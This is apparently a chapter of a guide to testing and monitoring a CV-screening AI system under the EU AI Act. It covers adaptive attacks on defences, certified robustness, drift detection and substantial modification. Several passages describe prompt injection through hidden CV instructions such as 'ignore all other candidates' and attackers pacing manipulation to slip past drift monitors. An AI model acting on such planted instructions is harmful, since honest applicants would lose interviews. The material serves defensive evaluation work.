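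An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no new defences were tested against adaptive attacks in 2017, but a third were in 2018 and nearly all were by 2020. They attacked 13 recent defences, most of which had passed their developers' adaptive tests, and substantially weakened every one.

| Defence | Developers' result | Result after a stronger adaptive attack | Who attacked it |
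|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% accuracy | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Random resizing and padding of the image | 32.8% accuracy | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Cleaning the image with a generative model | 46% accuracy | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Keeping only the strongest signals in each layer, with adversarial training | 50.0% accuracy | 0.16% | Tramèr and colleagues |
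| Detecting attacks by adding noise to the image | 71.4% of attacks detected | 0% | Tramèr and colleagues |

The developers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without considering how their own differed. Some also stopped their attacks too early. The fourth defence in the table made the model's output jump when the image changed slightly, so the gradient at any one point was misleading. Its developers ran their attacks for only 20 to 40 steps. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image, which smoothed out the jumps and gave them a useful direction for the attack.

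The detector in the last row relied on a peculiarity of the attacks its developers had tried. Those attacks produced images that the model either classified with unusually high confidence or classified correctly once a little noise was added. Tramèr and colleagues made images for which the model's internal scores resembled those of a normal picture from another class, and the detector caught none of them. A filter for suspicious CVs could likewise miss subtler manipulation if the company tuned it on crude instructions such as "ignore all other candidates".

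These results don't show that every defence fails. Tramèr and colleagues chose their 13 cases to illustrate different ideas, so the cases are not a random sample, and the researchers say some of the underlying techniques may still have merit. Adversarial training held up when Athalye and colleagues attacked it. But the results are a good reason to distrust a high score reported by a defence's own developers, who have an incentive to stop attacking it once the score looks good.

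Defences for language models have the same problem. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 recent defences, most of them in more than 90% of attempts, although most of the original evaluations had found attack success rates near zero.

Tramèr and colleagues argued that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own analysis, but that may be less true now. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacker, run by a language model, that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds in response to what the defence did. The attacker made more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups in which a model had to keep secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held was a filter in ordinary software that checked each response before the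 user saw it.

That result supports putting restrictions outside the model, but it applies only partly to recruitment. Software can detect a secret in an answer by comparing the answer with the secret, but an undeserved score of 95 looks the same as a deserved one.

The company can run some simple checks on its own tests. Allowing larger changes should never make an attack less successful. If the testers may replace the entire text, they should be able to get any verdict they want, for instance by pasting in a strong candidate's CV. If they can't, the test is faulty, and its other results probably overstate the system's robustness too.

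### Public benchmarks in 2026

RobustBench, which Tamponi and colleagues mention as a standardised way to compare models' adversarial robustness, mainly covers image classifiers and small changes to pixels. It lets researchers compare defences under the same attacks and spot exaggerated claims. Its rankings are almost irrelevant to a system that reads CVs. Even for images, a standard set of attacks is only a starting point, because a new defence may withstand those attacks and still fail against one designed for it.

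AgentDojo, the prompt injection benchmark that Garby and colleagues used in 2026, is closer to the screening system. It has realistic tasks, tools the agent could misuse and a ready-made set of injections. The tasks have remained more useful than the injections. Nasr and colleagues tested two defences that let through as few as 1% of the benchmark's fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks on the same tasks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

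In 2026, a poor result on AgentDojo's built-in attacks is still informative because a system that fails against published injections is unlikely to resist new ones. A good result, such as CaMeL's, is weak evidence that a system will resist new attacks, partly because developers can tune it to a public benchmark, even unintentionally. The screening company could use AgentDojo's format to write its own tasks, with real job descriptions, several file types and injections it keeps private.

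### Certified robustness

Attacks can reveal weaknesses but cannot prove that none remain. *Certified robustness* is a mathematical guarantee that no change to the input within a stated limit will alter the model's answer. The most widely used method for large models is randomized smoothing. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves the following guarantee for this method.

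To classify an image, the method makes many copies, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let pA be the probability that the model gives the top answer on a noisy copy, and pB the probability of the runner-up. The answer then cannot change as long as the attacker moves the image by less than

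R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. This radius is an ℓ2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Within it, an attacker could change each of 1,000 pixel values by about 5 brightness levels out of 255.

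The proof uses the overlap between two clouds of noisy copies, one around the original image and one around the altered image. If the attacker changes the image only slightly, the clouds are nearly the same, so the model's votes on them cannot differ much. Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst possible model, which has a straight boundary between two answers at right angles to the attacker's change. For a change of size d, the top answer's share of the vote in that model falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ). With the numbers above, a change of 0.3 reduces the share from 90% to about 75%, and a change of 0.64 reduces it to 50%, where the guarantee ends. No method could guarantee a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

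In practice nobody knows pA exactly, so the method estimates a cautious lower limit for it from a large sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per image for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. They accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. To predict an answer without certifying it, they could use 100 copies, which took 0.15 seconds.

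### What the certificate leaves out

A certificate guarantees that an answer is stable, but the answer can still be wrong. Researchers therefore report *certified accuracy*, the share of test inputs for which the model's answer is correct and certified at a given radius. Certified accuracy on ImageNet was 49% at a radius of 0.5.

The guarantee also covers only changes within the certified radius. Rotating a photograph slightly can change thousands of pixels by more than that radius, although a person still sees the same object. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes an attack by Ghiasi and colleagues that exploited this limitation. Their altered images were outside the radius but looked unchanged, and the system certified its wrong answers.

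When the vote is close, the method gives no answer, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could cause this on purpose. In a hospital or a recruitment office, a person then has to handle each undecided case.

For the screening company, the largest limitation of randomized smoothing is that it suits images better than documents. A little random noise can be added to a brightness value, but not meaningfully to the word "nurse". *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that researchers have extended smoothing to other measures of distance and to geometric changes, but that it remains designed for classification. Even a guarantee against the replacement of three words would not cover an extra paragraph in white type. A firm limit in the software, such as giving the model no access to email, is a more attainable guarantee for this system.

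### Later improvements to smoothing

An ordinary classifier performs poorly on noisy images, so developers originally had to train one on noise. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) instead cleaned each noisy copy with a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to remove noise, and then used an existing classifier without retraining it. The table gives the best ImageNet results of both methods, with ordinary accuracy in brackets.

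| Certified radius | Cohen and colleagues | Carlini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% (67%) | 71.1% (82.8%) |
| 1.0 | 37% (57%) | 54.3% (77.1%) |
| 2.0 | 19% (57%) | 29.5% (60.0%) |
| 3.0 | 12% (44%) | 13.1% (60.0%) |

The gain is large for small changes but almost disappears for large ones. At a radius of 3.0, another method from 2021 had already reached 23.4%.

In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) trained the classifier on the cases that the cleaning step handles worst. They reported a certified accuracy of 74% at a radius of 0.5, with an ordinary accuracy of 79%. But they certified only 100 ImageNet images, so the margin of error is about nine percentage points, and the lead over 71.1% could be chance.

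The other obstacle is computation, since certification typically takes 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the model for each input. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of these runs with a calculation of how noise passes through the model, which made certification up to 494 times faster on small devices. The calculation treats the model as roughly linear near each input. The paper gives a theoretical justification for the resulting certificates, but an assessor should ask how accurate the approximation is for the model being assessed.

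### What a run of failed attacks can prove

Suppose 300 attacks on the screening system all fail. If the true success rate were p and the attempts were independent, the chance of seeing no success would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the attack success rate is below about 1%. When no attack succeeds, dividing three by the number of attempts gives this upper limit approximately. It is about 10% after 30 failed attacks and 0.1% after 3,000. If 10 of 200 attacks succeed, the observed rate is 5%, but a true rate of up to about 8% is still plausible.

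The calculation holds only if the attempts are independent, and red teams' attempts rarely are. A tester might take ten basic tricks and write 30 versions of each. If all the versions of a trick tend to work or fail together, the company has closer to ten observations than 300, and ten failed attempts show only that the success rate is below about 26%.

It also holds only for attacks chosen the same way as the tested ones, and a cheat will look for an attack that isn't on the company's list.

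The output filter in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Because the attacker built new attempts on the failure of earlier ones, using the shortcut to put the leak rate below 0.02% would be misleading. The result is still impressive because the filter withstood a persistent attacker that adapted to it.

The company can solve part of this problem by running two separate tests. In the first, skilled testers look for new attacks for a fixed period, and the company reports what they tried and found, without a percentage. In the second, the company draws 300 CVs at random from unsuitable applicants and applies the strongest attack found so far to each. Because the CVs are a random sample, if none gets through, the company can say that this attack would work on fewer than about 1% of such CVs. A new attack may succeed more often,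 so it needs to be measured separately.

A repair can make the count of successful attacks misleading. If the company blocks the 12 attacks that succeeded and then reruns the same 300, a perfect score shows only that the repair works on those 12.

### Whether robustness costs accuracy

The results of Cohen and colleagues are good evidence for a trade-off between robustness and ordinary accuracy. More noise lets them certify larger changes, but it also hides details that the model needs. When they raised the noise level σ from 0.25 to 0.5 and then to 1.0, ordinary accuracy fell from 67% to 57% and then to 44%. They compare this with a finding by Tsipras and colleagues that adversarially trained networks with higher robust accuracy tend to have lower ordinary accuracy. Tamponi and colleagues mention a similar trade-off with batch normalisation, a common training aid that improves accuracy but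 makes some models easier to attack.

Certified accuracy and ordinary accuracy have risen together over time, which could not have happened if every gain in robustness required a fixed loss of accuracy. Between 2019 and 2022, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 rose from 49% to 71.1%, while ordinary accuracy rose from 67% to 82.8%. Hedayatnia and colleagues also improved on the earlier method, raising certified accuracy from 68% to 74% and ordinary accuracy from 76% to 79%, though on a small sample.

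However, these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the defence, because the 2022 system used a much larger classifier and more training data. Without smoothing, that classifier had an accuracy of 88.6%, so protection still lowered accuracy by almost six points at the smallest radius and nearly 29 at the largest. Better models and methods seem to have reduced this loss.

All of this evidence comes from images. In a system built around a language model, how much a defence reduces performance depends on where in the system it is applied. Removing invisible text should hardly affect honest applicants, whereas CaMeL's policy checks cut the number of tasks it completed by almost half. The company has to measure each defence's effect on performance, including for the groups named in its documentation.

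The figures for accuracy and attack resistance must come from the same version of the system with the same settings. Otherwise a provider could measure accuracy with the filters off and attack resistance with them on, and advertise a combination of results that the system doesn't achieve with either setting.

### Setting an acceptance criterion

The AI Act sets no pass mark for attack tests, and guidance on compliance doesn't always supply one. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) translates the Act's requirements into concrete checks. Its check for robustness to attacks is whether the provider conducts red teaming, so a system that failed every attack could still satisfy it. Even under the draft standard prEN 18282, the provider will probably have to justify its own pass marks.

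Tamponi and colleagues argue that the tolerance should depend on the context and be stricter where the risk is higher. One way to set it is to work backwards from the harm. Suppose 20 of an employer's 1,000 monthly applicants try a hidden instruction, and each success takes an interview from one honest applicant (illustrative figures). If the company decides that this may happen at most once a month, the attack success rate can be no higher than 5%. But a trick that works will spread, so the company should plan for 100 applicants trying it, which lowers the limit to 1%.

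The limit also determines the size of the test. To show a rate below 1% with 95% confidence, the company must test about 300 random CVs if none succeeds, or about 470 if one does. With two successes in 300, the observed rate is 0.7%, but the true rate could be as high as 2%. The company has neither met the criterion nor shown that the true rate is above 1%, so it should test more CVs or improve the defence.

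Different attacks need different criteria. For the screening system they might look like this:

| What the test covers | Illustrative criterion | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction that raises a score | Success rate below 1%, with 95% confidence, for the strongest known attack | One honest applicant displaced a month at most |
| Theft of other applicants' data | No success, and no permission that would make it possible | A single success could expose 40,000 people |
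| Rewording without false claims | The model is misled no more often than trained recruiters who read the same CVs | Nobody can prevent persuasive writing |
| Ordinary accuracy with all defences on | Above 90% overall and above 88% for each documented group | Honest applicants should not pay for the defence |
| Honest CVs that the filters send to a recruiter | At most 3% | Recruiters have limited time |

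The third criterion is the most debatable. A phrase that fools the model works against every customer, whereas a recruiter's weakness affects only one employer. An assessor could therefore reasonably ask for a stricter limit on phrases that work for many different CVs, although it seems unfair to fail a model for something that also fools people.

An assessor who cannot repeat the whole test can still check whether it was rigorous. The company should have set the criteria before seeing the results, and the testers should not have been the people who designed the defence. They should have known how the defence worked and had enough time to adapt their attacks to it. The assessor can also try a few new attacks. If one competent person finds a successful attack in an afternoon that the company's 300 attempts missed, the reported rate is probably unreliable.

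The report should state the test conditions alongside the verdict. Athalye and colleagues ask for specific claims that others can test, such as an accuracy figure stated with the permitted change and the attacker's access. For the screening system, "resistant to prompt injection" would be too vague. A claim that another tester could try to disprove would name the release and state that two testers with full access to it spent ten working days looking for attacks. It would also state that their best hidden instruction worked on none of 300 random CVs from unsuitable applicants, and that accuracy on unaltered CVs was 91% with the same settings.

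## Measuring performance as conditions change

A claim like that applies to one release and to the job applications of one period. The 91% figure can become wrong because applicants, jobs and recruiters change, even if the software stays the same, or because a supplier has altered a component. The company has to notice the drop in performance and then find its cause, since the remedy for one kind of change can be useless or harmful for another.

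### Four kinds of change

*Data drift* is a change in a system's inputs. For example, more applicants might photograph their paper CVs with a phone, and the parser misreads photographs more often than typed files. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* gives the example of a hospital that upgrades its X-ray machine, which changes how the images look.

In *concept drift*, the right answer for the same input changes. After a warehouse installs robots, its recruiters may invite people who can repair machines to interview and reject others they would have invited a year earlier, even though the CVs look the same as before.

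A *feedback loop* might start when the screening system rarely recommends people who are changing careers, so fewer of them apply and the company sees fewer cases that could reveal the error. The company also learns how well people do the job only if it hires them, so if it retrained the model on those results alone, it would have no evidence about good applicants whom the system rejected.

A *silent supplier change* happens when the firm that hosts the licensed model alters it without telling its customers. For example, the firm might save money by serving a compressed version with less precise parameters. If this lowers every score by three points, applicants who would have scored just above the interview threshold no longer get interviews, although neither they nor the job has changed.

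### Monitoring with correct answers

The most direct check is to have recruiters re-rate a random sample of each month's applications, including rejected ones, without seeing the scores. With 400 re-rated applications and an accuracy of 92%, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08 / 400) ≈ 0.027,

or about 2.7 percentage points. In most months the result will therefore lie between 89.3% and 94.7% even if nothing has changed. A real fall to 90% is inside this range, and an alarm set at 89.3% would catch it in any one month only about a third of the time. To reduce the margin to one point, recruiters would have to re-rate about 2,800 applications a month, which takes 280 hours at six minutes each.

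The margin is wider for small groups. If a tenth of applicants have foreign qualifications, a random sample of 400 will include about 40 of them, and the margin for that group is 8.4 points. The company could instead re-rate 100 applications from this group and 300 from everyone else, but it then has to weight the results by each group's share of applicants. If the system is right about 74 of the 100 and 282 of the 300, the raw share is 356 out of 400, or 89%. The correct estimate for all applicants is 0.1 × 74% + 0.9 × 94% = 92%.

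The recruiters' standard may change too. To check, the company can mix 50 applications from the original test set into the monthly sample. If recruiters now judge them differently, that suggests concept drift. Recruiters who have worked with the system for years may also have adopted its preferences, which would raise their agreement with it even if it hadn't improved. Some of the re-raters should therefore be people who don't use the system.

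### Monitoring without correct answers

Re-rating 400 applications takes 40 hours, and the results arrive late. The company can measure other things immediately for every application, such as the mix of file types or the distribution of scores. A common measure of how far a mix has shifted is the population stability index,

PSI = Σ (q − p) ln(q/p),

where p is a category's share in a reference period and q is its share now. Suppose typed files fall from 50% to 40% of applications, online forms stay at 30%, and photographs rise from 20% to 30%. The index is

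(0.4 − 0.5) ln(0.4/0.5) + 0 + (0.3 − 0.2) ln(0.3/0.2) ≈ 0.022 + 0.041 = 0.063.

This is below 0.1, the usual alarm level, but the new mix can still reduce accuracy. If the system is right about 96% of typed files, 90% of forms and 85% of photographs (illustrative figures), the change in mix alone lowers overall accuracy from 92% to 90.9%.

The alarm level is a rule of thumb that is not adjusted for sample size. With ten categories and only 100 applications, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.09, so a small employer would get frequent false alarms.

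The index can miss concept drift completely because it compares only inputs, not the correct verdicts. At the warehouse with the new robots, the mix of CVs is the same as last year, so the index is zero. The distribution of scores is also unchanged, because the model gives the same CVs the same scores. But if the correct verdict has reversed for 5% of applications, accuracy may have fallen from 92% to about 88%.

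Buscemi and colleagues include drift detection among their checks for Article 15, but they describe it as monitoring changes in the data distribution and evaluating how the system behaves under them. A provider could do both and still miss concept drift.

The company needs a different check to detect changes the supplier makes without telling it. It can run the same 300 CVs through the system every night. Since these inputs never change, a lasting shift in the scores means that something in the system has changed. The table compares the three methods.

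| Change | Mix of inputs | Same 300 CVs every night | Blind re-rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data drift | Detects it if the company tracks the right feature | Misses it | Detects it if accuracy falls enough |
| Concept drift | Usually misses it | Misses it | Detects it if accuracy falls enough |
| Feedback loop | Sometimes detects it | Misses it unless the model has retrained | Detects it if the re-raters are independent of the system |
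| Silent supplier change | Misses it | Detects it | Detects it if accuracy falls enough |

### Adding up small falls

Several slightly bad months in a row are stronger evidence than one. A CUSUM chart (short for "cumulative sum"), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the shortfalls:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + (92 − aₜ) − k).

Here aₜ is the accuracy in month t, in per cent, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation, usually half the fall that the company wants to detect. For a fall of two points, k is 1. The total cannot go below zero, so a good year doesn't offset a later decline. The alarm goes off when the total exceeds a chosen level h.

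| Month | Accuracy | Shortfall minus allowance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.5% | −1.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 90.5% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 89.5% | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 90.5% | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 89.5% | 1.5 | 4.0 |

No single month is below 89.3%, so a monthly limit at that level would have missed the fall. The CUSUM alarm goes off in month 4 with h = 2 and in month 5 with h = 3.

A lower alarm level gives earlier warnings but more false ones. For 400 re-rated applications a month, a standard approximation gives roughly these averages:

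| Alarm level h | Time between false alarms | Delay after a two-point fall |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 years | 3 months |
| 3 | 9 years | 4 months |
| 4 | 25 years | 5 months |

The best level depends on the consequences of each error. If the system handles 10,000 applications a month, every extra month of delay means about 200 more wrong verdicts. A false alarm might require 80 hours of additional re-rating. The company should therefore probably choose h = 2 and accept a false alarm every three years.

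### Do models get worse with age?

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) tested four standard types of model on 32 datasets about weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices. They simulated thousands of deployments, training each model on one year of data and testing it on later data. They then divided its error on the later data by its error at the time of training, so a ratio of 1 meant that the error had not changed.

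Vela and colleagues found that performance declined over time in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset they tested, although they had chosen data without abrupt changes. Some models stayed accurate for years while their data drifted. On one dataset, a neural network predicted well for about a year and then failed abruptly, while a simple linear model stayed accurate. They conclude that data drift alone cannot explain failures or serve as the trigger for retraining.

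The 91% figure is a poor guide to how often a CV screener's performance would decline, because all the models predicted numbers, such as tomorrow's temperature, and none was a language model. Two other findings are probably more useful to the company. In some models, the typical error hardly changed while the gap between good and bad predictions widened, so an average can hide the decline. In a model of hospital waiting times, a patient's age or gender could raise the prediction, lower it or make no difference, depending on when the researchers had trained the model. The company therefore has to repeat its subgroup checks after every retraining.

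A well-known case from medicine mainly shows differences in performance between places, though it is often cited as evidence of decline. Epic, a maker of hospital software, sold a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it on nearly 40,000 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine from 2018 and 2019. Its AUC, a measure of how well it ranked patients, was 0.63 (guessing gives 0.5), according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its information sheet, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.

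Part of the gap came from a disagreement about how to define sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes to define the condition. Recruiters could similarly disagree about who counts as a suitable applicant. Later tests of the same model elsewhere produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026).

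Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The new version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, and did better at every site. Even so, only 13 to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. To catch 60% of cases, one site needed an alarm threshold of 14 and another needed 37. The study did not track performance over time, but this difference between sites gives the screening company a good reason to monitor each employer separately, since a threshold that works for a hotel chain may be wrong for a hospital.

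### Silent changes in hosted language models

Developers can often choose a "pinned" version of a hosted model, which the supplier is supposed to leave unchanged. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, developed a cheap way to check whether the model has changed. They send the letter "x" and ask for one token in reply and the log probabilities of the most likely tokens (the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns them). The log probabilities vary slightly even when the model stays the same, partly because the service processes many customers' requests together.

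The method therefore calculates how far apart the averages from two groups of requests are, then shuffles the requests between the groups many times and recalculates. If the shuffled groups are rarely as far apart as the real ones, the model has probably changed.

In laboratory tests on 290 altered versions of five models, the new method reached an AUC of 0.915. Repeatedly asking the model 100 algebra questions scored 0.878, and comparing longer answers scored 0.670. The margins of error for the two best methods overlap, so the new method's clearest advantage is its lower cost. Hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14, compared with $332 for the algebra questions.

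Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 hosted models from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or about one per model every 14 months. Thirty-four affected models whose parameters anyone can download, which users might expect to be especially stable. The 19 OpenAI models in the study showed no changes. The researchers asked four providers about suspected changes, but two did not reply and two declined to give details. Some of the 37 may have been harmless, because the method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware and does not measure whether answers got worse.

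*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats the problem as a test of whether the model's parameters are still the same, with trade-offs between false alarms, missed changes and cost. The screening company faces the same trade-offs with its 300 nightly CVs. A few odd scores may be chance, so it should compare averages over several nights before complaining to the supplier.

Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the services they could reach through one large gateway return log probabilities. The screening company would like its supplier to provide log probabilities, although it withholds them from its own customers to hinder attackers.

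### Telling an attack from drift

Drift, a mistake or an attack can each cause the same fall in accuracy. In 2025, xAI's model Grok ran on the platform X with altered instructions three times. According to Chauvin and colleagues, xAI blamed two incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Users would have had little chance of telling from the answers alone what caused each incident.

The screening company has more evidence and can first check whether the scores of the 300 fixed CVs have changed. If they have, the cause is in the system, and the company may find an explanation in the release log or get one from the supplier. Otherwise, the cause is probably in the new applications or in the recruiters' standard.

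Someone should then read about 50 of the misjudged applications. Drift tends to cause errors in both directions, so some good applicants miss interviews and some weak ones get them. Manipulation mostly causes undeserved recommendations, because applicants who manipulate the system want interviews. If 45 of the 50 errors are undeserved recommendations and 30 of those CVs share an unusual phrase, the company can delete the phrase and score the CVs again. A sharp drop in the scores would show that the phrase had raised them.

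It doesn't show that anyone meant to cheat, since honest applicants may have copied the phrase from a careers website. The company can correct the scores without finding out whether anyone meant to.

An attacker who knows about the monitoring has good reason to imitate slow drift. Suppose someone sells manipulated CVs and limits sales so that the CVs cause only five extra wrong verdicts per 1,000 applications. Accuracy falls by half a percentage point, which is less than the allowance k, and the CUSUM alarm with h = 2 takes more than a year on average to go off. At 10,000 applications a month, the CVs cause over 600 extra wrong verdicts in that time.

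A check that uses last month as its reference also misses slow changes. If the share of CVs with a certain phrase rises from 20% to 60% in ten equal monthly steps, the PSI for each step is below 0.01, but the PSI between the original 20% and the final 60% is 0.72. The company should therefore keep a fixed reference from the time of release alongside the monthly one.

The most dangerous error is to mistake planted applications for drift and retrain the model on them, which completes the attack. The company should rule out manipulation as far as it can before retraining.

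### Measuring resistance to attack again

A model's resistance to attack can change even when its accuracy doesn't. A supplier might modify its model to block a newly published attack and accidentally make another attack more effective. Compressing the model might have a similar effect.

Since attackers also improve, the company can keep two sets of attacks. One stays the same from release onwards, while testers rebuild the other each quarter with the best methods they can find. These invented results, with 300 attempts in each set, show how to read them:

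| Quarter | Successes, unchanged attacks | Successes, latest attacks | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Starting point |
| 2 | 1 | 12 | Attackers have improved |
| 3, if nobody repairs the system | 10 | 14 | The system itself has become weaker |

The company would have missed the problem in the second quarter if it had used only the unchanged set, and it needed that set as well as the latest one to tell whether the attacks or the system had changed.

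### A monitoring rule

The company promised consistent performance: accuracy above 90% overall, no more than two points below the release figure, and above 88% for each documented group. It can now turn that promise into a rule that allows for sampling error. The limits below are illustrative.

| Check | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum level | Monthly estimate below 90% | Re-rate 800 more applications within two weeks |
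| Running total | CUSUM above 2 | Re-rate 800 more and look for a cause |
| Trend over 12 months | Fitted line falls by more than 0.22 points a month | Investigate, and retrain if the cause is drift |
| Subgroups | Quarterly estimate below 88% for any documented group | Re-rate more of the group, and have recruiters check its rejections meanwhile |
| Fixed CVs | Lasting change in scores without a new release | Question the supplier, and repeat accuracy and attack tests |
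| Attack tests | Success rate above the agreed limit, or any theft of data | Contain the problem, repair the system and retest it |
| New release | Any change to the model, its instructions, the parser or the filters | Retest before use |

The trend test fits a straight line through 12 monthly results. The 95% margin on the line's slope is about 0.22 points a month, so a steeper fall is unlikely to be due to chance. The test can detect a steady decline even if no single month is especially bad.

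The extra samples prevent overreaction. Even when true accuracy is 92%, a monthly estimate falls below 90% about once every year and a half. Subgroups cause more false alarms because there are several of them. If a group has 120 re-rated applications in a quarter and a true accuracy of 92%, its estimate falls below 88% about 5% of the time. With ten such groups, the chance that at least one estimate falls below 88% in a given quarter is about 40%. If someone has stolen data, the company should not wait for a larger sample, because a single case is enough reason to act.

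If the larger sample confirms a fall in performance, the right response depends on the cause. Restoring the previous release makes sense when the fall began with an update or a poisoned retraining. It doesn't help with concept drift, because the old release is just as outdated, and the company can't reverse a change to a model that only the supplier can restore. In those cases, recruiters have to take over the affected decisions until the company has a better version.

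The Commission plans a voluntary template for monitoring high-risk systems after release, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. Companies still have to choose their own limits, and they should set them before the first results come in.

### When an update becomes a substantial modification

Some repairs change a system so much that the AI Act treats the result as a new product. Article 3 defines a *substantial modification* as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, the check before sale that a system meets the Act's requirements. To qualify, the change must also affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the system's intended purpose. Article 43 then requires a new assessment, even if only the current deployer keeps using the system.

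*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) applies the definition to a retailer's screening system, which its vendor had assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also uses the system to decide on promotions and adds attendance records and video analysis, the change is likely to be substantial. Schnurr leaves open whether four smaller changes are substantial. The answers in the table are the most plausible readings of the definition, but none is certain.

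| Change | Probable answer |
|---|---|
| The retailer uses the system for all its jobs | Substantial, because the vendor assessed it only for entry-level jobs |
| The retailer regularly retrains it on the last 12 months of applications | Not substantial if the vendor planned this and results stay within the assessed limits |
| The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off | Not substantial if the vendor assessed that range of settings |
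| The vendor switches to a newer language model, which significantly changes accuracy | Substantial unless the assessment covered the switch |

Whoever makes a substantial modification becomes the provider of the modified system. A retailer could therefore take on all of a provider's duties by changing a few settings. The screening company can prevent this by allowing only settings it has tested.

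The Act is not entirely clear about how much a system must change before it needs a new assessment. Article 3 requires that compliance "is affected", while Recital 128 refers to any change that "may affect" it and gives a new operating system as an example. Under the recital's wording, almost any update to a language model could count. The article is the binding text, and its narrower reading also makes more sense in practice, because a company that needs a new assessment for every security fix will issue fewer fixes.

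Schnurr suggests that official guidance could include performance thresholds and lists of examples, and points to the Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act. The draft's test is whether a software update creates new ways to attack a product or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. By this test, removing invisible text from CVs is routine maintenance, but giving the model access to email is not. Article 96 of the AI Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, which Schnurr described as forthcoming in June 2026.

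When a modification requires a new assessment, EU guidance on product rules allows the company to skip tests of anything the modification doesn't affect. This helps when the company replaces the parser, but much less when it replaces the language model, because the model influences nearly every result.

A supplier's unannounced change is a particular problem because the definition applies regardless of who made the change or whether the provider knew about it. The company could be selling a system that nobody has assessed in its present form. Its contract should therefore guarantee a fixed model version and advance notice of any replacement, and the company can use the nightly CVs to check whether the supplier keeps to these terms.

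Changes can also cause harm without being substantial in any single system. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital updates a model that estimates surgical risk, and the new version is more accurate for elderly patients. But two other systems that use its scores, one to advise on anaesthetics and one to set ward alarms, may get worse because their developers tested them with the old scores. If the screening company passes its scores to an employer's scheduling system, it should test both systems together after each update.

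### Planning changes in advance

A provider can avoid repeated assessments by describing future changes in the first one. For systems that keep learning after release, Article 43 expressly provides that changes are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation. A similar approach can work for systems that a company retrains from time to time, because the general definition in Article 3 covers only changes that the provider had not foreseen or planned.

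The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed procedure for medical devices, the *predetermined change control plan*. Congress gave it a legal basis in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the specific changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and release each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, though changes outside the plan may need one.

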